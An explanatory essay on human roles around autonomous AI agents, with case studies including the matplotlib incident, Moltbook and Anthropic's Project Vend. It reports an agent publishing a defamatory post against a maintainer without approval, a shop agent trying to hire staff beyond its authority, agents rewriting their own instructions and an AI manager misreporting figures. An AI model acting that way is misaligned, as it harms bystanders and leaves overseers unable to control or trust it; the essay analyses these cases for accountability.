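# Who sets up, pays for and checks the work of autonomous AI systems

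## What does it mean to say that AI never acts in a vacuum?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person, plans the steps itself and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, a code editor or an email account. Agents now write software, answer customers and prove theorems, and people commonly say the AI did the work "by itself". Others object that an AI system never acts in a vacuum, because people set it up, pay for the computers, can watch it and decide whether to check what it made. They usually conclude that there is always a person to hold to account.

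Engineers and historians of technology made this point about spacecraft and submarines well before anyone made it about chatbots. The trouble with the sentence "AI never acts in a vacuum" is that it can express a near-truism, a factual claim that could turn out false, or a moral claim that no fact about computers would settle.

### A proof and the people around it

In November 2026 a startup called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a problem in the theory of quantum computing that had been open since 2008. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system had a complete proof during the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the problem, reported the news on his blog and credited AI in the post's title, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*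 (2026).

Yet a good many people appear in the story, and four roles cover most of them.

- Setup is everything that people decide before an agent starts, such as its training, instructions, tools, permissions and schedule. Anthropic trained the model, which it has not released to the public. PSI built the research system around it and chose the problem. Aaronson names David Turturean and Jim Halverson as the leaders of the effort, and Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, gives Turturean as the author of the paper.
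- Funding is paying for the computers, the electricity and the use of a model. PSI ran the system on its own infrastructure.
- Supervision is watching, approving, steering or stopping an agent while it works. Once the system had a proof, PSI turned it to related open problems, and along the way the system improved the original result twice.
- Review is checking finished work before anyone uses or publishes it. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted the result. Halverson made a further check and the physicist Phiala Shanahan studied the Lean version, according to InternetUA's *ШІ за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford, who had earlier proved a special case, read the proof and wrote an exposition of it for other experts.

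The proof also builds on ideas from Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others, who had no part in the run. PSI decided when to announce the proof, and Aaronson, who knew about it for several weeks, had to keep quiet until then.

None of this makes the title of Aaronson's post wrong, because on PSI's account the system found the proof and no person on the list did. He ends by congratulating Turturean, Halverson, the company and Claude (Anthropic's model), and says he does not know how much PSI's own software contributed and how much came from the model inside it. An ordinary reader has little chance of dividing up the credit from a press release when Aaronson, whose name is on the theorem, cannot do so.

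### Autonomy, and three positions for a person

*The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two meanings of "autonomy". Self-sufficiency is how far a machine can take care of a task without help. Self-directedness is how far it is free from outside control in choosing its own steps. A machine can have much of one and little of the other. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more for themselves than NASA let them do. A sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them because the consequences of a mistake would have been too serious. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. They use "over-trust" for cases where people let a machine direct itself in a situation it cannot handle. When a machine is both highly self-sufficient and highly self-directed, the people who work alongside it may no longer be able to tell what it is doing or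 why.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy is largely a setting that somebody chooses. A developer can decide how freely the agent operates even when its capabilities and environment are fixed. For example, the same model can be set to ask before every purchase or to make purchases all night without asking.

Engineers describe the person's position in relation to a control loop. With a human in the loop, the system's output takes effect only after a person acts or approves, as when an agent drafts an email and its owner presses "send". With a human on the loop, the agent sends emails without waiting, while the owner watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the agent sends them while the owner is asleep. Bradshaw and colleagues use "out of the loop" to describe NASA's Remote Agent, software for directing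 distant spacecraft. Signals took too long to travel to Earth and back for a controller to respond to an urgent problem in time.

Even the Remote Agent had designers, a budget and scientists waiting for its data. "Out of the loop" describes people's position during a particular stretch of work, and that position can change within one job. A mathematician may be out of the loop while a system searches for a proof and in the loop when it is time to publish it. Oversight consists of supervision and review, together with the authority to act on their findings. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of AI agents in scientific settings, divides oversight into auditing after the fact, monitoring in real time and steering. Auditing is a kind of review, while monitoring and steering are kinds of supervision.

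### The argument in steps

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. People build every AI system and start it.
2. The system runs on resources that people supply: computers, electricity, accounts and money.
3. People can watch the system while it works, and they can check its output before they rely on it.
4. So the system's work has human authors, and there is someone to hold to account for it.

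To be accountable, in this sense, is to have to explain an outcome and bear its consequences, whether or not one caused it directly.

*Reframing AI Discourse* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2017) makes the fullest case that AI never acts in a vacuum. It distinguishes a "computational artefact", which is a program together with any sensors and moving parts, from an "AI system", which also includes the people and institutions that make the artefact useful. A military drone can select a target under conditions that its programmers specified, but people still decide when to launch it, what to tell it beforehand and when to bring it home. Its strike counts as an act of war only because governments treat it as one. Johnson and Verdicchio use the term "sociotechnical blindness" for the habit of overlooking all the people involved, including those who decide which research to invest in and those who monitor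 and maintain the machine.

The claim that AI never acts in a vacuum is a useful corrective, but it is persuasive partly because of how it defines "AI system". If the term means a machine plus the people involved with it, then every AI system includes people, whatever we discover about machines. Those people could still be doing a lot or very little.

The argument resurfaced in early 2026 with Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents on which the agents seemed to found a religion and plot against humanity. In *On Moltbook*, Schneier (2026) reposted a passage from *MIT Technology Review* in which Cobus Greyling, of the agent company Kore.ai, said that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". In his own newsletter, Greyling writes both that humans control every step and that the agents "post autonomously within human-set boundaries". These claims differ, because a person who sets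 a boundary has not directed each thing that happens inside it. *Much Ado About Autonomy*, another newsletter essay, makes the more defensible point that today's agents inherit their credentials, identity and permissions from the humans who deploy them.

Steps 1 and 2 are hard to dispute for any system running today. The word "can" matters in step 3, because there are many things people can check but never do. Step 4 draws two conclusions at once, one about authorship and one about accountability. These often go together, but an editor may have to answer for an article that somebody else wrote.

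### Older versions, from robotics

Bradshaw, Hoffman and their co-authors Matthew Johnson and David Woods were responding to a 2012 report on autonomy by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. The board had told commanders that no machine is fully autonomous, any more than a soldier or a sailor is, and that people supervise all machines to some degree. Bradshaw and his colleagues agreed, and added that even a thermostat can look autonomous if its job is narrow enough. The same thermostat would no longer look autonomous if it were used as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. In their view, autonomy describes how a machine, a task and a situation fit together, so it makes no sense to treat it as a component that an engineer can add.

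Several of the other myths on their list concern how machines affect people's work. Machines change that work, but designers tend to assume that they replace people one for one or multiply what people can do. A household robot may do many things on its own, but its owner then has to set goals, monitor its progress and step in. Bradshaw and colleagues also cite what Woods and Erik Hollnagel call the law of stretched systems, under which organisations respond to technology that makes a task easier by demanding more work at a faster pace. Automation therefore may not leave anyone with spare time to supervise.

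The paper discusses responsibility only briefly. It says that people hold only other people responsible for consequences, and that only people decide how much authority to delegate to a machine. That describes how institutions behaved in 2013, but the paper gives no argument that it must be so.

The comparison with soldiers also has an implication that the people who use it may not intend. A soldier depends on a state for training, pay, equipment and orders, and officers supervise him. He still makes his own choices, including some that his officers neither ordered nor expected. If a soldier can surprise his commanders despite this dependence, a machine may be able to do so too.

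David Mindell, a historian and electrical engineer at MIT, gave historical support for this idea in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), which covers submersibles, aircraft, Predator drones and Mars rovers. In *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries*, an excerpt from the book, Mindell (2015) recalls looking for a job at the Deep Submergence Laboratory in Woods Hole in 1988. He went on to pilot undersea vehicles around ancient shipwrecks and the wreck of the *Lusitania*. According to Hathaway's review, the book challenges three myths: that technology progresses in a line from direct human involvement to remote control to full autonomy, that machines take over human jobs one for one, and that robots can operate entirely on their own.

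Mindell's best example is Apollo. In a talk transcribed by VoiceTube, he says the engineers of the Apollo computer first thought the interface would need two buttons, one for going to the Moon and one for coming home. The astronauts ended up with an elaborate mix of instruments and controls. In a 2015 interview with IEEE Spectrum, he said Soviet spacecraft of the period were more automated than NASA's, mainly because Soviet computers were worse. Better computers let NASA give its astronauts a subtler part in the flying. He said human judgment tempered the machine's autonomy in every one of the 30 to 40 cases in his book. In his view, the aim should be a "perfect five", the middle of MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-point scale of automation, with the person able to move the machine up or down the scale as the situation requires.

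Bradshaw and colleagues would keep the flexibility but drop the scale. They object that a single mission involves many functions at once, each with its own changing division of labour, so no one number describes the whole mission.

Mindell's forty years of examples are good evidence about that period, but they establish less about what machines will need from people next. They come mostly from expensive vehicles in dangerous places, where one machine has a whole team behind it and a failure may kill someone. A software agent costs far less to run, and its owner may start hundreds. Mindell's own forecast is another reason for caution. In 2015 he expected fully autonomous cars only in niches such as Disney World and college campuses, and he asked who had shown that such a car was safer. Driverless taxis have since gone into regular service on city streets.

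### Three readings

The sentence "AI never acts in a vacuum" can be a causal claim that whatever an AI system does begins with people, a practical claim that the work is no good unless people still take part in it, or a normative claim that people ought to review it. Speakers shift between these claims, and they tend to cite Mindell's histories in particular as proof of all three.

The causal reading, that every AI action can be traced back to a human, is the safest. The relevant evidence is about who configures agents, who pays for them, and whether an agent could ever earn enough to cover its own costs and launch other agents without being asked. Even if one did, Johnson and Verdicchio would trace the chain from machine to machine until it reached a human designer. A claim that can be defended this way in every possible case has little content, and it doesn't show that anyone controlled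 or foresaw a given act.

Johnson and Verdicchio call an artefact autonomous when the conditions it meets at run time determine its course of action, without human intervention. They imagine a program that buys shares in the best company on the market. Its author knows the rule but cannot say which shares it will buy without knowing the state of the market. If the program breaks ties with a random number, even its author may be unable to predict the choice. So the more autonomous the artefact is, the less the person who started it knows about what it will do.

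Johnson and Verdicchio argue that the unpredictability of AI systems has limits. A robot vacuum cleaner may take an unpredictable path across the carpet, but it will not fly, because nobody gave it the parts to do so. Microsoft's Twitter chatbot picked up racial slurs from users, but it did not learn to use internet banking. This argument works well for machines with few capabilities. It is much weaker for an agent with a browser, a code editor and a payment card. Such an agent can do only what its tools allow, but that rules out very little, because the tools its operator gave it allow almost anything a person could do at a desk. Johnson and Verdicchio also grant that an instruction can enter a machine's memory indirectly, through machine learning, without a programmer having written it.

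Data from Moltbook give a rough measure of how often people direct the agents they start. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites a finding by the security firm Wiz that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, or about 88 agents per account. In the causal sense, then, people were behind every agent on the site. Li then tried to find out which agents had a person prompting them. The agents' software wakes them on a regular "heartbeat", typically every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly even intervals, and a person who steps in should disturb the rhythm. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a ratio above 1.0 as human-influenced. The remaining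 29.9% fell in between.

Timing is indirect evidence, since technical faults can also make an agent post irregularly. But a 44-hour shutdown of the site gave the method some support. Every owner had to log their agents in again, and 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall. Li also found that none of the six phenomena that went viral began with a clearly autonomous agent. Greyling was therefore largely right about the famous posts, but probably wrong about "every step", because some agents seem to have made posts on schedule that their owners caused but nobody chose.

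The causal reading cannot supply the evidence that the practical reading needs. A thermostat, for example, keeps a house warm without further help from the person who installed it. Whether an AI agent resembles the thermostat depends on the task and the model. Finding out requires comparing work done with and without people, counting the errors that supervisors and reviewers catch, and adding up the cost of catching them. It also requires asking whether another AI system or a program like Lean could do the same checking. The answers may change with each generation of models, so a claim that people are still needed should specify which models it covers.

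The practical reading also doesn't imply the normative one. Having someone else check it would improve almost any shopping list, but nobody has a duty to do so. Conversely, a court might want a human judge to sign a ruling even if the judge's reading never improved it, because the losing party is owed someone who can answer for it. Deriving duties from facts requires a moral premise. Johnson and Verdicchio's premise is that releasing a machine that can harm people is a human act, and those who release it are responsible for what follows. On that basis they reject the "responsibility gap", the alleged case in which a machine does harm and no person can fairly be blamed.

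Others place the duty before release. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues against building systems that can write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance, because such freedom could let them override human control. It favors semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, as a better balance of risk and benefit. The Defense Science Board's statement that no fully autonomous systems exist is compatible with this view, because the board used "fully autonomous" to mean machines that depend on nobody. But the paper's warning assumes that people who set up a system can still lose control of it.

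The normative reading therefore depends on moral argument, on what laws and professional rules require, and on whether people can fulfill the duty. If reviewers working at a realistic pace miss most of the serious errors, requiring a person to review the work will put a reviewer's name on record but do little for the people who rely on the work.

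## Who sets up an autonomous AI system, and how much does the setup decide?

Setting up an AI agent in 2026 is the work of several groups of people who mostly never meet. Data workers label examples and rate answers. A developer trains the model. A deployer, usually a company, puts the model to use and gives it tools and permissions. An operator writes a particular agent's instructions, sets its schedule, opens its accounts and starts it. A hobbyist who runs an agent at home is both deployer and operator. While it runs, the agent decides whatever these people have left open.

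### Labelling and rating

Rojas (2025) reports in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* that people have to sort and annotate thousands of crime-scene images before a generative AI system can learn to write an autopsy report. For chatbots, people also remove harmful material from the training text, write example answers to difficult prompts, and rank the model's answers by preference. The developer then trains the model to give answers like the highly ranked ones, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

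The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, surveyed data workers in India and Kenya in 2022 and 2023. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy*, by ILO researchers Rani and Williams (2026), reports the results, though the views in the article are their own. About 55% of the Indian workers and up to half of the Kenyan workers had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Kenyans earned $1.10 an hour, whether they did piecework for an online platform or worked for an outsourcing company. Indians earned $3.90 an hour on platforms and $2.20 at outsourcing companies. Workers averaged more than 40 hours a week, often with night shifts, and some content moderators had to finish a task every 50 seconds. Over half of the Indian outsourcing workers had no social security.

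Other surveys have found similar problems. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites Oxford's Fairwork project, which surveyed more than 700 platform workers and found that none of 15 platforms did better than the "bare minimum" on pay and conditions. It also cites a 2025 Equidem survey in which 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya reported 60 incidents of psychological harm. Richer countries have such jobs too. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, cites reports that American workers improving Google's Gemini models lost their jobs in 2025 after raising concerns about pay and conditions.

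Rani and Williams argue that these conditions also make the product worse, because people on low pay and tight quotas put speed before accuracy, and early labelling errors carry through to the finished system. That is plausible, especially where people without medical training label medical images. But the surveys measured pay and hours, and the article gives no error rates.

Raters influence a model's habits. A rater in Nairobi who preferred the politer of two answers in 2023 helped, along with many others, to make a model polite, but she did not know who would run it or what they would ask it to do. In an article subtitled "The Convenient Fiction of Autonomous Intelligence", Rani and Williams show convincingly that the technology depends on human labour for its abilities. That dependence does not mean that any of those workers decided what a finished model did on a particular occasion three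 years later.

### The developer's training

The developer decides what the raters rate and what the model learns from their ratings. It can also train a model on a written description of the character it wants. In late 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, got Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its own values. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have used the document to train the model's personality, rather than supplying it as a system prompt, which gives the model instructions each time it runs. Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed that the document was part of training, as Willison (2026) reported when Anthropic published a constitution for Claude.

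An operator cannot change the model by editing that document, because training has already turned it into tendencies, such as what the model refuses to do and how it treats people who disagree with it. These tendencies have to serve millions of users, so they leave most particular decisions open. An operator who dislikes them can switch to another developer's model.

### Tools, permissions and instructions

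A model on its own only produces text. A framework makes it an agent by passing that text to tools and feeding the results back to the model. OpenClaw, an open-source framework, dates from November 2025 and had 600 contributors within three months, according to Willison. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) describes it as running on the user's own machine with any model, with no central server between user and agent.

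*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a paper about a model that runs on personal devices, reprints an example of OpenClaw's built-in instructions. The agent can run commands, browse the web, send messages, set timers and start further agents. The instructions state that the agent has no independent goals, and they tell it to prioritise human oversight and to "pause and ask" when instructions conflict.

A rule of this kind makes an act less likely, but withholding a permission can make it impossible. One programmer on the discussion site Hacker News recalled leaving a coding agent to write software libraries in a loop. The agent often tried to publish them to public registries. The programmer has since kept passwords and access keys out of the setup.

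Operators usually write their instructions in plain English. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that whenever an agent wakes, OpenClaw inserts a set of text files into the prompt describing the agent's personality, skills and surroundings. The agent can edit any of these files. At each scheduled wake-up, called a heartbeat, it can also check email or contact people, even when nobody is talking to it.

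People other than the operator can also shape an agent's setup. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that Moltbook offered an add-on that told agents to fetch a file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follow it. Operators who installed the add-on agreed in advance to instructions that Moltbook could later rewrite. The instructions included the advice to "be the friend who shows up", so some of the sociability on the site came from Moltbook. Li likewise traced one of Moltbook's six viral phenomena to the platform's design. Moltbook's founder has said that his OpenClaw agent built the whole platform without human-written code. If so, an agent may have done part of the setup for thousands of other agents.

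### The matplotlib incident

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun sent the project a pull request, a proposed code change that a maintainer must accept before it takes effect. The change offered a minor gain in speed and answered an issue labeled "Good first issue", according to Willison. The pull request was clearly the work of an AI, and Shambaugh closed it. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to its blog, where it had published a post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh and accusing him of prejudice. It later published an apology.

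The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. Shambaugh published the operator's account with his own analysis in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series on his blog, The Shamblog. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw in an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data out of reach. The operator rotated between models from several companies, so no company could see everything the agent did.

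The agent's job was to find bugs in scientific projects, fix them and open pull requests. The operator told it to set and manage its own timed reminders for almost everything, including checking for mentions and finding new projects. The operator also told it to build a website and write blog posts often, because reading the blog was easier than getting messages from the agent. This meant the operator could read the posts only once they were public.

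The operator guided the agent day to day with messages of five to ten words, such as "what code did you fix?" When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack and admits not reviewing the post before the agent published it. The operator's statement also contains the words "I did tell it what to say", but the context suggests that a "not" is missing. After the agent passed on the angry reactions, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running for six more days. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* notes that the reason for this delay is unclear. It also quotes the operator's apology, which is conditional and begins with "if".

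In an earlier post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh used public GitHub data to reconstruct when the agent was active. The agent worked for 59 hours without a long break, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours after it started.

### The personality file

The operator also released the agent's personality file, SOUL.md. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it was, and he quotes a blogger who called it "a very tame configuration". The file contained no jailbreak, the kind of contorted text that people use to get a model past its safety training.

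It looks less tame than OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the file an operator gets by default. The *SOUL.md personality guide* includes a prompt that operators can paste in if they find their agent bland, and the agent then rewrites its own SOUL.md.

| | Default template | Ready-made prompt | MJ Rathbun's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | "You're becoming someone." | No change | "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" |
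| Opinions | "Have opinions." | "Strong ones." | "Have strong opinions." |
| Disagreement with others | "Disagree, prefer things, find stuff amusing or boring." | "You can call things out." | "Don't stand down." |
| Limits | "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." | "Delete every rule that sounds corporate." | "Everything else is fair game." |

"Everything else" in the last cell means everything except being "an asshole" and leaking private information. So the file had a rough rule against what the agent went on to do, but the rule did not prevent it. The file lacked the default advice to ask before acting externally, and the operator's habit of replying "dont ask me" also discouraged the agent from asking. The agent may have had a similar rule elsewhere, because OpenClaw recommends a separate file for operating rules. By late May 2026, the OpenClaw template had a line about checking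 before "public or outbound actions nobody asked for". The attack on Shambaugh fits that description, at least on the operator's account.

Several lines of MJ Rathbun's file share wording with the ready-made prompt, including a ban on opening with "Great question" and the rule that brevity is mandatory. It is unclear which text came first. If the operator pasted in the prompt, much of the brash tone came from the prompt's writer, and the agent may have dropped the advice to ask first because it sounded corporate. This is a guess, and it can be hard to identify who wrote an agent's instructions even when the file is available.

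A commenter on Hacker News attributed the attack to how developers train models. The commenter argued that developers reward models for calling out apparent discrimination, and that the flattering file led the agent to mistake a rejection for discrimination. If so, an agent with fairly normal values misread the situation. Nobody can test this properly without knowing which model wrote the post.

### Three explanations

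Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI. These are one man's judgments, and he was the target, but he has set out his evidence in unusual detail.

The evidence for a human impostor is weak. Shambaugh notes that no attack of this type had happened before, and he cites Li's Moltbook study for an estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity. He adds that the figure might reflect people prompting their agents. That reading is better, because Li measured the share of agents whose irregular timing suggested human prompting. The study therefore better supports the idea that an operator directed the attack. Shambaugh also doubts that an impostor wrote the posts, because back-to-back posts of about 1,000 words appeared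 too quickly for a person to have researched and written them, and their style was full of the usual marks of AI prose.

The possibility that the operator directed the attack is harder to dismiss. The operator is anonymous, gave what Shambaugh calls a half-hearted apology and could have invented the account, including the personality file. The operator could also have messaged the agent during the 59 hours. OpenClaw was fashionable, so pretending that an agent had acted alone would have attracted attention. Someone also launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency an hour or two after the story began to spread, though Shambaugh thinks opportunists were probably behind it.

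Shambaugh's evidence that the agent acted unprompted includes its long run of activity, the blog and tools that were already in place, and the operator's statement. The personality file fits the behaviour, and the copy the agent posted matches the operator's, apart from some missing lines at the end. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for a troll. The attack stayed online after the apology, as if nobody was monitoring the site. The agent also said that the operator's corrective guidance came only after the incident, but in the same exchange it claimed to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh gives the comment little weight.

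Much of this evidence shows that software wrote the post, but it is less useful for judging whether someone asked for it. A ten-word message telling the agent to write something nasty about Shambaugh would have led to the same prose, the same speed and the same 59 hours of activity on GitHub. The apology and the lack of further attacks count against a malicious operator, but not decisively. An estimate of 75% seems reasonable, though the evidence doesn't justify certainty.

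Shambaugh divides the 75% into two possibilities, without giving separate odds. The operator may have written a combative file and neglected the predictable result. The misspellings in "Your a scientific programming God!" and "1st ammendment" suggest that a person wrote those lines. Or the agent may have made the file combative by editing it, as the default file suggests it do, and many lines do read like AI writing. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, the operator cannot say which model introduced or changed the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", and assumes that the file drifted after the agent joined Moltbook. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the misspelling "ammendment" in the free-speech line, since language models do not typically make that mistake. Shambaugh suspects a mixture, in which the operator wrote several lines first and the agent added to them.

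The public record covers what the agent did on GitHub, but not the messages it received. OpenClaw stores its data on the user's machine, and each model company handled only part of the traffic, so the operator is probably the only person who could produce a full record. Without that record, outsiders cannot confirm which model wrote the attack, what the personality file said that day or whether the operator sent an instruction. The AI Incident Database's entry for the case accordingly uses the word "allegedly".

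Shambaugh thinks the exact answer matters less than people suppose, because either way harassment has become easy to carry out and hard to trace. That is true for a victim, but the answer matters a great deal to the claim that people control what their agents do. In the most likely account, the operator chose the machine, models, accounts, blog and reminders, and decided that the agent should act without asking, but nobody chose the attack. Finding out how likely that setup made an attack would require running the agent many times with the same files and the same rejection, and counting the attacks.

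### Instructions that the agent may edit

When an agent can edit its own instructions, it is harder to tell what a person chose. In its first session, the agent reads an instruction file that its operator wrote or accepted. If the agent changes the file, the next session begins with instructions that are partly its own. After several weeks, the file may mix the operator's lines, OpenClaw's defaults, the agent's revisions and ideas the agent picked up from other sites. Because this operator rotated between models, one company's model may also have been following edits made by another's.

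The template does ask the agent to tell the user when it changes the file, but this doesn't let the operator veto the change, and it is of little use to someone who has told the agent to stop asking. An operator could make the file read-only or keep every version of it. OpenClaw's personality guide recommends "versioned" instructions for a stable personality, and a version history would have shown when "Don't stand down" appeared. Leaving the file open to the agent was therefore also a choice, or at least a default the operator accepted. The operator remains connected to whatever the file became because they let the agent change it, even though they didn't decide what it should contain.

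### People presented as software

People also make the opposite mistake and credit an AI with work that humans did. Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, told investors that it completed online purchases "without human intervention", and he raised more than $40 million. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged him with fraud. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, a release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center completed the purchases by hand, and the app's true automation rate was "effectively zero percent".

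These are allegations, and Saniger pleaded not guilty. The case was still at an early stage in June 2026. That month, the law firm Quinn Emanuel described it in *The First Real Test* (2026) as the first case over false claims about AI to head towards trial instead of a settlement.

After a news article questioned the technology in 2022, Saniger allegedly said that Nate used "humans-in-the-loop" only for a few purposes, such as payment risks and unusual purchases. He allegedly hid that people were doing nearly all the work.

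Many systems fall somewhere in between. Driverless cars, for example, can rely on remote human assistance, as Rani and Williams note. Nate's app and MJ Rathbun both had people behind them, but if the accounts are right, Nate's contractors made almost every purchase themselves, while MJ Rathbun's operator had not read the post. Someone who sees only the finished purchase or post may be unable to tell which arrangement produced it. Nate tracked its automation rate on an internal dashboard, and prosecutors say Saniger restricted access to it.

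## Who pays for an AI system to run, and could one pay its own way?

An agent stops running when nobody pays for it, whatever its operator has decided in advance. It needs a model, a computer to run its framework, and accounts with services such as email and web hosting. Some agents also have money to spend on goods, advertising or human labour.

### The bill for a long task

Model companies usually charge for each token the model reads or writes. A token is a chunk of text a little shorter than the average word. Reading can make up most of the bill for a long task, because a simple agent framework sends the model the whole record of the work so far at every step. If each step adds k tokens to the record, the model reads about k × n(n + 1)/2 tokens over n steps.

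A 200-step task that adds 1,000 tokens per step produces a record of 200,000 tokens, but the model reads about 20 million in total because it rereads the record at each step. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, the reading alone would cost about $100. If the company charged a tenth of the price for text the model had already read, the cost would fall to about $11. Without that discount, doubling the number of steps would roughly quadruple the cost, so operators have good reason to cut old material from the record.

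A café in Stockholm gives a rough idea of what a business agent costs to run. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, put an agent called Mona in charge of it. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café makes fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that on many days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café takes in. Ten coffees and pastries might bring in $50 to $100, so the tokens probably cost tens of dollars a day.

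Individuals pay for agents by subscription or by usage, employers pay for the agents their staff use, and laboratories pay for their own experiments. Investors pay indirectly when they cover the losses of a company whose agents earn too little. The model company's bill does not include the additional cost of checking an agent's work.

### Payment as a means of control

Payment seems to support the claim that someone is always accountable, because the payer can stop the agent, can be identified from billing records, and usually benefits. This holds fairly well for a customer with one account at one company.

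The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun switched between several companies' models. This mainly weakened those companies' power to stop the agent, because an agent that loses one account can carry on with another. The operator could still have stopped it by shutting down its virtual machine. However, someone has to notice a reason to stop an agent, and stopping it does not undo what it has already done.

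An agent's financial commitments can also continue after it is switched off. Andon Labs also has a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, run by an agent called Luna. According to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, which quotes NBC News, Luna arranged the shop's internet service, rubbish collection and security system. The founders of Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, and would still owe the rent if they switched Luna off.

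Billing records can help identify who is behind an AI system, but they may not lead to the right person. A model company knows whose card it charges and can often match the account to the text that passed through it. If an operator uses several companies, an investigator has to find out which ones and combine their records. If the model runs on the operator's own computer, there is no model company to ask. Even a complete set of bills may lead only to an employer with thousands of staff, any of whom could have written the instructions.

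The argument from benefit is that whoever gains from an activity should bear its costs. It works well for a company that sells code its agent writes. It is harder to apply to MJ Rathbun's operator, who described a social experiment and had no obvious income from it. An experiment that loses money can still benefit its funder by providing knowledge or publicity. A customer who talks an agent into a discount also benefits, without paying for the agent.

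### Project Vend

The best-documented attempt to have an AI system earn money began at Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a shop there for about a month. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, nearly all of whom worked for Anthropic.

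The experimenters gave Claudius a starting balance and told it that it would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. Andon Labs employees restocked the shop for an hourly fee set out in Claudius's instructions. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler, without telling Claudius.

The shop lost money. Its steepest loss came when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes, which employees had started requesting as a joke, and priced them below cost. Claudius also didn't accept an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius announced a plan to drop discount codes but was offering them again within days.

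Anthropic described the second phase in a December 2025 follow-up, also called *Project Vend*. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, ran the shop with better tools, and the business expanded to New York and London. Weekly losses largely stopped. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The shop still could not reliably make a profit on its most popular items.

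Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager, Seymour Cash, which helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them and tripled the number of refunds. In one message, Seymour reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

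People still did a lot of the work in this phase. They delivered goods and stacked shelves, and they made every purchase because Claudius had no way to pay suppliers. They also stepped in when Claudius made mistakes. After Claudius accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive, the project's overseers had to take back control. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, until an employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone.

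Anthropic then let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system in their newsroom. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), the journalists talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its inventory. This is a serious problem for any agent meant to support itself, because people will try to get the money in its account.

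Profit in Project Vend was also an incomplete measure of independence, because a shop can make money on snacks while somebody else pays for its model. The published part of Claudius's first instructions sets a price for human labour but none for computing. Anthropic's account of the second phase does not mention the cost of running the models, even though Claudius and Seymour sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" all night.

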